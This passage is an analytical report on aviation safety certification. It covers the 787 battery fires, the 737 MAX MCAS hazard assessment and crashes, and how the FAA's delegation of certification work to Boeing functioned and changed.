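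The investigators found no link between how the system was connected to the aircraft's power and the start or spread of the fire. They considered flammable materials the most significant deficiency, especially the cover of the insulation blankets, which had met the flammability standards of the time. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the entertainment system caused the crash, and there is even less support for blaming its connection to AC Bus 2.

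A better connection would probably not have saved the aircraft. The TSB believed the fire was already sustaining itself by the time smoke reached the cockpit, so cutting the power then would have been too late. Using the CABIN BUS switch also stopped the fans that drew air towards the back, and hot gases then moved forward towards the pilots.

The TSB still criticised the approval, but listed its faults as risks rather than causes. It found that the FAA's process had not ensured that Santa Barbara had people who knew enough about the MD-11 to assess the power connection. The FAA had also effectively let Santa Barbara do part of the work of the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which judges whether a modified aircraft is still suitable to operate, although FAA procedures did not allow this. The connection was a mistake regardless of what started the fire, and a pilot with the wiring diagram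 and the smoke checklist could have found it before the first flight.

### A new kind of battery for the 787

On 7 January 2013 cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. A mechanic opened the rear equipment bay and saw flames at the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. The aircraft had flown for only 169 hours. Nine days later, the same model of battery failed in flight on an All Nippon Airways 787, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. The FAA grounded the US 787 fleet that day. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation of the Boston fire as *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

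Each 787 carried two of these lithium-ion batteries, each with eight cells. A cell contains long rolls of coated metal foil, separated by thin plastic and soaked in a flammable liquid. If the foils touch, current flows inside the cell and heats it. Above a certain temperature, the chemicals begin to react and give off heat, which makes them react faster, a process called thermal runaway. The cell swells and vents smoke, and it may heat neighbouring cells until they do the same.

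The FAA knew about this danger. Its battery rules did not adequately cover lithium-ion technology, so in 2007 it set nine special conditions for the 787. One required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Others covered toxic gases, leaking fluids, automatic control of charging, and the heat from a short circuit in the battery or any of its cells.

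Boeing's September 2009 safety assessment listed two hazards for the battery. It graded venting with fire as catastrophic, and venting or smoke without fire as hazardous. Boeing's engineers thought overcharging was the only known way to start a fire, so they added protection to make that rarer than once in a billion flight hours. They treated a short circuit inside a cell as a cause of venting without fire, which had to meet only the target for hazardous events, one in 10 million flight hours.

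This classification depended on the assumption that runaway in one cell would not spread to the others. The assessment neither stated nor justified this assumption.

### One nail in one battery

The main evidence that runaway would not spread came from a test that GS Yuasa, the battery's Japanese manufacturer, ran in November 2006. Its engineers drove a steel nail into one cell to cause a short circuit. That cell heated up and vented smoke, while the neighbouring cells got warmer but did not vent.

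They did this once, on a preproduction battery at the temperature of a typical flight. They left the battery case electrically ungrounded, although it was grounded on the aircraft, and grounding gives current another path. After the 2013 failures, American and Japanese investigators repeated the test under different conditions.

| Who ran the test | Temperature | Case grounded? | Did runaway spread? |
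|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 10–15°C | No | No |
| NTSB and a US testing laboratory | About 11–14°C | Yes, by one wire | No |
| NTSB and a US testing laboratory | 70°C | No | Yes, to every cell |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | 70°C | Yes | Yes |

Six tests are too few to separate the effects of heat and grounding, but they show that the 2006 result did not hold across the battery's operating range. Boeing had set the maximum operating temperature at 70°C, the same limit as for the nickel-cadmium batteries in its other aircraft. The NTSB found that the new cells began heating themselves at about 62°C, so a battery could begin to move towards thermal runaway within its permitted temperature range.

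There had been other warnings. In the same month as the nail test, a development battery caught fire at Securaplane, which was building the charger. Investigators never established the cause but suspected an internal short circuit followed by the overcharging of at least one other cell. In July 2009 another battery vented in a laboratory, again probably because of an internal short circuit. After each event, the suppliers redesigned parts of the battery's electronics with Boeing's approval. The FAA knew about both events.

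In the 2009 event, the failure stayed within one cell. A Boeing representative cited this at a 2013 NTSB hearing to defend the company's testing. The NTSB replied that the test was not designed to find out whether runaway would spread, so it should not have counted as confirmation that it would not.

### Predicted and observed failures

Boeing predicted that the battery would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when both events had happened. If the prediction was right, the expected number of events in that time was

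52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052.

When events are rare and independent, the chance of two or more is roughly half the square of the expected number. For an expected number of 0.0052, that is about 1 in 74,000. The NTSB gives the rate for "the 787 battery", which could mean each battery separately. If it does, the expected number doubles to 0.0104, because every aircraft has two batteries, and the chance rises to about 1 in 19,000.

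The prediction still looks wrong even allowing for the fact that an airliner has many predicted failure rates and people only do this calculation for the component that has just failed. If the 787 had a thousand such predictions, all correct, the chance that at least one would look this bad would be only about 1 in 74.

Two events are too few to measure the true rate precisely. The simple estimate is one in 26,000 hours, almost 400 times the prediction. Even if the true rate were one in 146,000 hours, nearly 70 times the prediction, the chance of two or more events so soon would have been only 5%.

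GS Yuasa had based the predicted rate on about 14,000 of its industrial cells, none of which had failed. The arithmetic was reasonable. If an eight-cell battery vents once in 10 million hours, each cell vents about once in 80 million hours. By the statistical rule that applied to the Nimrod's service record, 240 million hours of cell operation without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. The 14,000 cells would accumulate those hours in about two years of continuous operation. The NTSB accepted that the method was normal practice for parts used under similar conditions.

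But the result applied to the 787 only if its cells would behave like the industrial ones. On an aircraft, the cells would face repeated changes of altitude and very high currents when starting the auxiliary power unit. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the two uses. The two failures discredited the assumption that the industrial record applied, and checking the calculation would not have exposed that error.

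A small doubt about the assumption would have raised the predicted rate. Suppose the engineers had been 99% sure that the industrial record applied, and had thought that the batteries might vent once in 26,000 hours if it did not. The average rate across the two possibilities would have been almost five in 10 million hours, with about 80% of it coming from the 1% chance that the record did not apply. More data from industrial cells could not have reduced that part of the risk, so the engineers needed evidence about conditions on the aircraft.

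The calculation also covered only how often a cell would vent. A separate assumption was that venting would stay in one cell. The Boston fire alone disproved this, because all eight cells went into thermal runaway.

### What the NTSB found

The NTSB concluded that an internal short circuit started the Boston fire. It blamed the incident on Boeing's failure to require a design that could cope with the worst effects of such a short circuit, and on the FAA's failure to notice the omission during certification. France's accident investigators agreed about the short circuit but pointed out that nobody had found its cause.

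One possible source was GS Yuasa's factory, where the NTSB found that welding could leave metal debris in the cells and that flattening the rolls could wrinkle the foil. Final inspections could not reliably detect either defect. Thales, the French company Boeing had hired to design this part of the electrical system, audited GS Yuasa twice and found 11 discrepancies, but none directly concerned the manufacture of batteries or cells. Boeing relied on those audits and did not audit GS Yuasa itself before the fire.

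The FAA did not audit GS Yuasa either. Its Seattle office regarded the battery as a backup and therefore not critical, so the FAA's automated system for choosing which suppliers to inspect did not select the factory. This was the same mistake as calling Swissair's entertainment system "non-essential". The 787 could fly without the battery, but Boeing's assessment rated a battery fire as catastrophic.

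Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf and the FAA's own engineers both reviewed the safety assessment, which did not state its most important assumption. Neither group noticed that the assessment left out the worst effects of a short circuit, so it is hard to blame delegation alone.

The NTSB thought better record-keeping would probably have exposed the gap. None of the documents agreed between Boeing and the FAA linked each special condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions and tests. Anyone who tried to make that link for the condition on uncontrolled heating would have found that no certification test put a cell into thermal runaway, and that the FAA had not asked for one.

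The draft FAA guidance that Boeing was using already advised engineers to build extra caution into the analysis or the design when they could not fully justify an important assumption. For the 787, this meant either testing much more widely or building a battery installation that could survive the failure of all eight cells.

After the grounding, Boeing did the second of these. It changed the battery to make runaway less likely to spread, then put it in a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The special conditions did not require that much protection. The FAA made the changes mandatory in April 2013. In January 2014, a technician at Tokyo's Narita airport saw white smoke coming from beneath another Japan Airlines 787. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) classed this as a battery event.

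## The hazard assessment of the 737 MAX flight-control software

As with the 787 battery, Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX depended on a critical assumption, in this case that pilots would recognise a fault in new flight-control software and correct it within seconds. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, a false reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

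Much of what follows comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and they sometimes judge Boeing more harshly than their evidence justifies. But they obtained about 600,000 pages of records and quote the important ones at length.

### Why larger engines needed new software

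In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737. The 737 sits low because it dates from the 1960s, when ground crews often loaded bags by hand. The engines on the previous generation cleared the ground by only 17 inches, compared with at least 28 on the 787, so Boeing had to mount the new ones higher and further forward.

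The new engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls and loses lift if this angle becomes too high, and the engines tended to push the nose up further when the angle was already high. In a steep test manoeuvre called a wind-up turn, pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back, although FAA rules require a smooth response. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem.

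MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves smaller surfaces called elevators. They use the stabiliser to "trim" the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without anyone pushing or pulling on the column. If the stabiliser moves too far, the elevators can't overcome it.

Boeing designed MCAS to keep the MAX's handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), though people often call it an anti-stall system.

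### One bad sensor, two crashes

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the delivered version worked. MCAS moved the stabiliser when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up and the measured angle passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. If the sensor was stuck on a high reading, the cycle could repeat indefinitely.

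On 28 October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX in Bali. On the next flight the sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out what was happening. The crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

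A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. They countered MCAS more than 20 times but did not fully reverse its last few movements. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019 the left sensor's reading on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The captain only partly reversed the first MCAS movement. The crew then seem to have used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, someone apparently turned the electric trim back on. The pilots made two brief nose-up inputs, then MCAS activated again. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

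### The first assessment

Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speed. To activate, it needed readings of both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, as in a steep turn, so a false angle reading alone would not have triggered it. It could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees.

Boeing's engineers then considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. They rated this "major" in normal flight conditions and "hazardous" during a steep turn. Both ratings depended on the pilots' response. Boeing assumed that a crew would notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the column becoming heavier. It also assumed that the crew would treat continuing stabiliser movement as a "runaway stabiliser", a failure pilots already knew, and respond within about four seconds.

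Boeing's own tests had given it reason for doubt. In 2012 two Boeing test pilots faced a runaway stabiliser during a steep turn in a simulator. One of them, with a colleague's help, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the outcome catastrophic, because it was too late to stop the aircraft from overspeeding. An engineer asked colleagues whether to keep the hazardous rating or "step up to catastrophic" on the assumption that some pilots would be too slow, and they kept the hazardous rating.

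The test does not show how common slow reactions are. If one of two tested pilots is slow, the true share could be between about 1% and 99%, with 95% confidence. The engineers could have narrowed that range by testing more pilots. Even a share of 1% would have mattered. If a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and one crew in a hundred reacts too slowly to survive, the aircraft would crash once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the permitted rate for a catastrophic failure.

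Boeing based its four-second assumption on FAA guidance. The FAA had asked a team of American and foreign specialists, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine the certification, and the team published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House committee quotes the team's conclusion that no studies supported the guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and respond to a failure.

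### The redesign of March 2016

Test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, because a control surface has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. The NTSB's description of the delivered version does not include an acceleration condition, so a false angle-of-attack reading was now enough to trigger MCAS in ordinary flight.

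The change also made the pilots' reaction time matter much more. On the two accident flights, the first MCAS movement lasted nine or ten seconds. If it covered the full 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser was moving at about a quarter of a degree per second. At that speed, the original version would have reached its 0.6-degree limit in a little over two seconds, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds would have faced the same movement as one who took ten. With the new version, the stabiliser would have moved about one degree after four seconds and 2.5 degrees after ten.

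Boeing reassessed the severity class for the revised system. After pilots tried the system in a motion simulator, Boeing mistakenly decided that the hazard was still major.

Senior managers approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS he had not known that it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

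### Who at the FAA knew about the new version

Boeing updated some documents after the redesign but not others, and different FAA staff saw different versions. The table is based on the House committee's account.

| Document or event | Did it reflect the redesign? | Who at the FAA saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's internal requirement sheets, six versions from 2015 to 2018 | Yes, from March 2016. All six also recorded the ten-second reaction | Apparently nobody; Boeing found no record of sharing them |
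| Certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment | No, they did not describe the low-speed extension | Staff reviewing the design |
| Certification test flights | Yes | Staff who took part in the tests, according to Boeing |
| Request to remove MCAS from the flight manual, 30 March 2016 | No, it described a system that operated far outside normal flight | An official in the Seattle group that decided on pilot training |

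Boeing has argued that it repeatedly told the FAA about the wider speed range, and the test flights support this. But watching MCAS work correctly at low speed does not show an official what a false sensor reading would do. The official responsible for training did not know about the redesign when Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the manual.

The international team found that Boeing's technical description lacked full details of when MCAS activated and how far it could push the nose down (AviationPros, *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*). The documents Boeing submitted also contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*).

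The FAA was partly to blame. It had reserved the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but handed both approvals to Boeing's delegates in the last months before certification. The international team also blamed the FAA's "limited involvement", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

When an aircraft has an unusual feature, the FAA usually writes an issue paper, which sets out a certification question it has to settle with the manufacturer. It wrote 88 for the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS. The international team thought staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have asked for an issue paper, and that the paper would have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators.

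### What the tests left out

Boeing tested an unintended activation by making the simulator's stabiliser move as MCAS would, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On the accident flights, the false reading also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The crews were dealing with these warnings before MCAS first activated. The NTSB compared the two accident flights with the earlier Lion Air flight and found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

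Boeing's staff had discussed a false angle reading in June 2016. They decided that MCAS needed no redesign because other systems would also react to the failure and MCAS was "small in comparison". They treated the warnings from those systems as a reason to worry less about MCAS, although the warnings would make MCAS harder to recognise. A week earlier, an engineer had told a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if the angle reading was faulty, but it did not do so on either accident flight.

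Boeing's engineers and test pilots also considered repeated activation of MCAS. On a test flight that month, a pilot found MCAS undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft. One engineer asked whether this was a safety problem. A colleague did not think so, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". The engineers and test pilots concluded that repeated activation was no worse than a single activation. They recorded their reasoning in an email about the meeting but not in the certification documents.

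Their conclusion would be correct if pilots reversed every movement completely. If a busy crew reverses only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser is half a degree out of position after one activation and 5 degrees out after ten. That is as far out as two MCAS activations would move it if the crew did nothing. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that two unopposed activations made the control column too heavy to move.

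MCAS also behaved differently from the failure Boeing expected pilots to recognise. A runaway stabiliser keeps moving, but MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed and could start again five seconds later, so a crew could easily think they had fixed the problem. The Indonesian investigators added that pilots who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for the Speed Trim System, an older 737 function that also moves the stabiliser automatically.

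Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. Yet in its internal sheets, Boeing based the "hazardous" rating partly on "pilot training to recognize the runaway". An MCAS failure did not look like a runaway stabiliser, so Boeing could not adequately defend the rating by arguing that pilots already had training for one.

### What a stricter class would have changed

Boeing could rely on one sensor because it had rated unintended activation in normal flight as major. One false reading in 100,000 hours, the invented rate used above, would roughly meet the target for a major failure. If Boeing had rated the failure as hazardous, that rate would have been a hundred times too high.

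The hazardous rating for steep turns did not rule out a single sensor. If an airliner spends one hour in a thousand in such turns, a false reading would occur during one only about once in 100 million hours, which would be rare enough to meet the hazardous target.

A catastrophic rating would also have required Boeing to show that no single failure could cause the event. The simplest solution was to compare the two sensors already on the aircraft and switch MCAS off if they disagreed. If each sensor independently gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, both will do so on the same two-hour flight about once in 5 billion hours. Ice or poor maintenance could affect both sensors, so the real rate would be higher. The engineers would have had to look for such common causes.

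Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the Air Force's KC-46 tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column. After the crashes, Boeing changed the MAX's version to use both of that aircraft's sensors.

Comparing the sensors would have raised the question of how pilots would know that MCAS had switched itself off. In 2012 Boeing considered a separate warning light to show that MCAS had failed to activate, but it later relied on the existing Speed Trim light instead. Notes from a 2014 meeting list the loss of MCAS as minor if a warning told the crew and major otherwise. But a new warning could mean a new procedure, and Boeing was trying hard to avoid extra pilot training.

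### Why Boeing wanted MCAS to look like a small change

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training. The FAA grades such "differences training" from Level A, which can consist of reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft. Boeing wanted Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer.

Simulator training would have been slow as well as expensive. In early 2020 American Airlines had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 737 pilots. If it had run 20 hours a day, with two pilots in each two-hour session, training them all would have taken 210 days.

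In a December 2011 contract, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. Boeing would also reimburse some training costs if the FAA required a simulator. The House committee estimated that the agreement could cost Boeing nearly $400 million. That total appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy, and without them it would be about $280 million.

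The contract is not evidence that anyone weakened the safety assessment to avoid the penalty. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, told the committee's staff that they had been largely unaware of the contract. But they knew about the training goal. In May 2013 Teal listed a change connected with MCAS as a possible threat to Level B, although he later said he did not remember MCAS being a concern.

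That month a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe the system. According to the House committee, one wrote in a summary of the discussion that stressing the novelty of MCAS could lead to "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep the name MCAS within Boeing but describe the system externally as an addition to Speed Trim. A Boeing engineer who acted as an FAA delegate agreed.

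The description was technically accurate, since MCAS was part of the Speed Trim System. Boeing also points out that its employees repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and called it new. The meeting therefore does little to show that Boeing hid the system's existence, but it is good evidence that its staff chose the description partly to reduce scrutiny. They evidently expected closer scrutiny to cost money, but could not have known that it would also have given the FAA a better chance of finding the fault.

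### The flight manual

Boeing told at least one airline about MCAS. In July 2014 Mark Forkner, who later became Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, and a colleague showed Southwest a presentation with two slides about the system. The slides described the original version, which operated only near the limits of flight.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, a few hours after the managers approved the redesign, Forkner asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual and training material. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". This fairly described the first design, but the redesign had made it out of date. The FAA granted his request. The committee found no evidence that anyone had told Forkner about the redesign by then. Teal and Leverkuhn both thought somebody should have told him, but neither knew whether anybody had.

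In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted Level B training. In January 2017 Forkner asked the agency to remove MCAS from the tables listing the differences between the two models.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, defended the omission by saying that manuals should tell pilots what they need to fly the aircraft without overloading them with system details. This principle is sensible, but it doesn't justify leaving out a system whose safety rating depended on the pilots' response. The 2013 records also give a commercial reason for avoiding the name: the cost of changing manuals and training.

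### The decision to keep flying

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the MAX's flight manual. The instructions listed the warnings that a false angle reading could cause and told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. FAA staff had removed a mention of MCAS from a draft because they thought an unfamiliar name might confuse a crew in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the omission left pilots without an adequate understanding of the system. Three days after the order, Boeing described MCAS to airlines, many of which had asked for more information.

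The FAA also carried out a formal risk analysis, which predicted further fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on an update, a decision the House committee called gambling with the public's safety. In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's leaders that the crash was a "one off" and blamed poor pilot performance.

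The MAX had carried passengers for only 17 months when the first one crashed. If that was the average interval between crashes, the chance of another in the next four months or so was a little over 20%, even without allowing for the growing fleet. One crash is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and the FAA expected the new instructions to help. But to cut the chance to about 1%, the instructions would have had to prevent about 24 of every 25 such crashes.

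The Ethiopian crew apparently followed part of the order when they used the cutout switches. The order also told pilots to leave the switches in that position for the rest of the flight, which this crew seems not to have done. But by then they were struggling to hold up an aircraft that was badly out of trim. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash and was the last aviation authority to do so.

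### Concealment, error and loss of track

The severity class is the strongest evidence of honest error. Boeing's pilots tested the more powerful MCAS and still considered an unintended activation "major". The simulator test left out the false sensor reading, which is enough to explain the wrong rating without any deception.

People made decisions about a system they misunderstood because they had lost track of its design. Teal approved the design without knowing how many sensors it used, and an engineer wrongly believed that a shutdown would occur. The out-of-date certification plans caused similar misunderstandings at the FAA.

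Boeing's failure to report the ten-second reaction is harder to classify. At least four of its FAA delegates prepared, reviewed or received the sheets that recorded it, but no specific rule required them to report the result to the FAA. In a draft review after the first crash, FAA staff found gaps in what Boeing had told them about MCAS but no "noncompliances". Boeing could therefore follow the rules without telling the FAA about a test result that cast doubt on the severity class.

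There is stronger evidence that Boeing deliberately kept silent about a related warning. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing recorded that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, because the software had linked it to an optional display. Boeing planned to fix the fault in 2020. It prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it, and the committee could not explain why. Boeing did not publicly acknowledge the problem until after the Lion Air crash.

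In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Under an agreement that deferred prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines.

Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud later that year. They relied partly on a November 2016 message in which he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. He had just encountered MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. The message makes his second request look worse than the one in March 2016, because by January 2017, when he made it, he had reason to think the earlier description was wrong. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was complaining about a faulty simulator. A jury acquitted him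 in March 2022.

The acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove he had committed fraud. The FAA could still have had inaccurate information when it approved the manual. The verdict is also awkward for Boeing's admission, in which the company blamed the deception on two employees, because a jury cleared the only one to stand trial.

The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had breached its agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the deal. The department later reached a new agreement not to prosecute the company, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the case at the department's request.

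## Delegated certification at Boeing and how it changed up to 2026

The company's ODA unit included the Boeing delegates who knew about the test pilot's ten-second reaction but did not report it to the FAA. After the MAX crashes, official reviewers disagreed about how well delegation had worked. Congress changed some of the rules for delegation in 2020. In 2026 the FAA approved two more versions of the MAX and restored an authority it had taken away from Boeing.

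### How Boeing's unit works

The FAA created the ODA programme in 2005 and took four years to introduce it fully. Under the earlier system, the FAA appointed each engineer and an FAA contact oversaw their work, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Under ODA, Boeing appointed its delegates with little FAA involvement, and also paid and supervised them. It had about 1,500 delegates when the FAA was certifying the MAX.

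Suppose Boeing has to show that a fuel pump cannot ignite vapour in a tank. A Boeing engineer tests the pump and writes a report, and a delegate, also a Boeing employee, who specialises in fuel systems checks the report against the rule. The delegate can approve the report if the FAA has delegated the finding. Otherwise the delegate can only recommend approval, and an FAA engineer decides. Either way, the two Boeing employees have usually settled the technical questions before anyone at the FAA sees the report.

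Boeing managers and advisers acted as intermediaries between the delegates and the FAA's specialists, partly to spare the specialists many separate enquiries. The international team that reviewed the MAX's certification found that this arrangement had a drawback. Delegates could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly only to clarify a documented FAA method of showing compliance. A delegate with a less specific concern about a design had to raise it with colleagues, so the FAA might not hear of it.

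The international team counted 45 people in the FAA's Boeing office, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, counted 42 staff and 23 engineers. By the first count, there were about 63 delegates for every FAA engineer. An engineer who worked 1,800 hours a year and spent all of them supervising delegates could have given each one about 29 hours a year. These engineers also had to make the findings the FAA had not delegated, across five Boeing aircraft programmes.

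The Inspector General reported in 2015 that the FAA had no proper method for deciding how many people it needed to oversee delegates. The problems FAA inspectors found were often minor, such as paperwork errors. The auditors of military safety cases whom Haddon-Cave criticised similarly tended to check the process and miss the engineering.

### What the FAA handed over on the MAX

The FAA divides a project into certification plans and decides which of them to delegate. It is supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 plans. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

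Sources differ on how many plans the FAA delegated at the start. The Special Committee, a panel the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes, put the number at 35 of 93 in its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The international team estimated about 40%. In all three accounts, the FAA initially kept most of the plans.

The final delegated share, 87%, was not unusual. According to FAA data cited by the Inspector General, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. A high share would also matter less if the FAA had kept the work most critical to safety, but on the MAX it delegated the safety analyses that covered MCAS.

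The Special Committee said the FAA delegated more of the work as it became more confident in the design, the risk analyses and Boeing's ability to manage the work. This is a sensible way to use scarce engineers, since an official who has followed a system for three years can often tell when only routine work remains. But that judgment depends on an accurate description of the system. Boeing made MCAS more powerful in March 2016, while the FAA was still handing over work, and did not update the certification plans. Once the FAA had delegated a plan, its staff also saw fewer of the documents that might have given them a reason to take it back.

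The FAA sometimes delegated work to Boeing because it was short of staff, which has nothing to do with how dangerous a system is. In June 2019 an FAA employee objected that managers were delegating a safety assessment of the 787's lightning protection simply because the agency could not keep up with Boeing's delivery schedule.

### Evidence of pressure on delegates

Boeing surveyed its delegates in 2016, and a whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee overstated this in its list of findings when it wrote that 39% of Boeing's delegates had "experienced" undue pressure. A delegate might see potential pressure in a manager's daily questions about the schedule, which is different from an order to sign. People with a complaint may also have been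 more likely to respond.

Even on the milder reading, the survey is worrying, because a delegate's job is sometimes to refuse what the employer wants. It would take only a few delegates giving way to cause trouble. If approving an aircraft took findings from 300 delegates, and each independently had a 1% chance of giving way under pressure, the chance that at least one would is about 95%. Michael Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

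FAA investigators had already found that people who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing. By 2015 the agency had 13 enforcement investigations open against the company, over matters such as badly shaped fasteners and subcontractors who falsified records. Boeing settled them for $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. One term was that the holders of the top two posts in the ODA unit "will not advocate" for Boeing.

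A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the old system kept delegates honest because they knew they could lose their livelihood. But the FAA rarely removed delegates, and in one case it took more than three years to act on its concerns about a delegate's work.

The FAA's own staff also felt pressure from industry. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed all 7,147 people in the FAA's aviation safety branch between October 2019 and February 2020. Of the 1,814 who replied, 43% did not think the FAA delegated certification work appropriately. In the service that certifies aircraft, 56% said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and they did so soon after two crashes. But even if everyone else was content, that 43% is about 780 people, or one in nine of the whole branch.

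### What delegates kept inside Boeing

The House committee lists four matters that Boeing's delegates knew about but did not properly raise with the FAA: the decision to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, the repeated activation of MCAS, the ten-second reaction, and the sensor alert that did not work.

Pressure does not explain all of these cases. The engineer who asked in 2016 whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety problem was himself a delegate. Another delegate asked what a false sensor reading would do to MCAS. Both took their questions to colleagues, and the matter ended with their answers. A delegate who has heard a plausible explanation from a respected colleague has little reason to call the regulator, especially if the call would look like an accusation. A rule that made reports to the regulator routine would have helped more here than a rule against bullying.

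Some delegates doubted that the FAA understood what Boeing was sending it. In a February 2016 email, one complained that some Boeing groups described their test plans in great detail while others gave no detail. He called this a "crisis in confidence" because neither the FAA nor the delegates could be sure what they were agreeing to.

### When FAA managers overruled their specialists

FAA engineers challenged Boeing on several designs, but their own managers sided with the company. One of these designs was the cable that connects the pilots' pedals to the rudder on the 737. Fragments from a burst engine could cut it. Such fragments disabled the controls of a DC-10 in 1989, and it crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 people. The FAA had warned Boeing in 1997 that putting new engines on the 737 would mean reviewing its flight controls again.

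In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show that the MAX complied without redesigning the cable. At least six specialists refused to agree. The dispute went to a review board, which convened a panel of four engineers and two managers. In January 2017 the panel found that the managers' method did not meet the minimum level of safety the rule required, and the board agreed. The responsible manager replied that the FAA had followed all its rules and procedures. The FAA certified the aircraft in March, although at least 18 of its officials had recommended otherwise.

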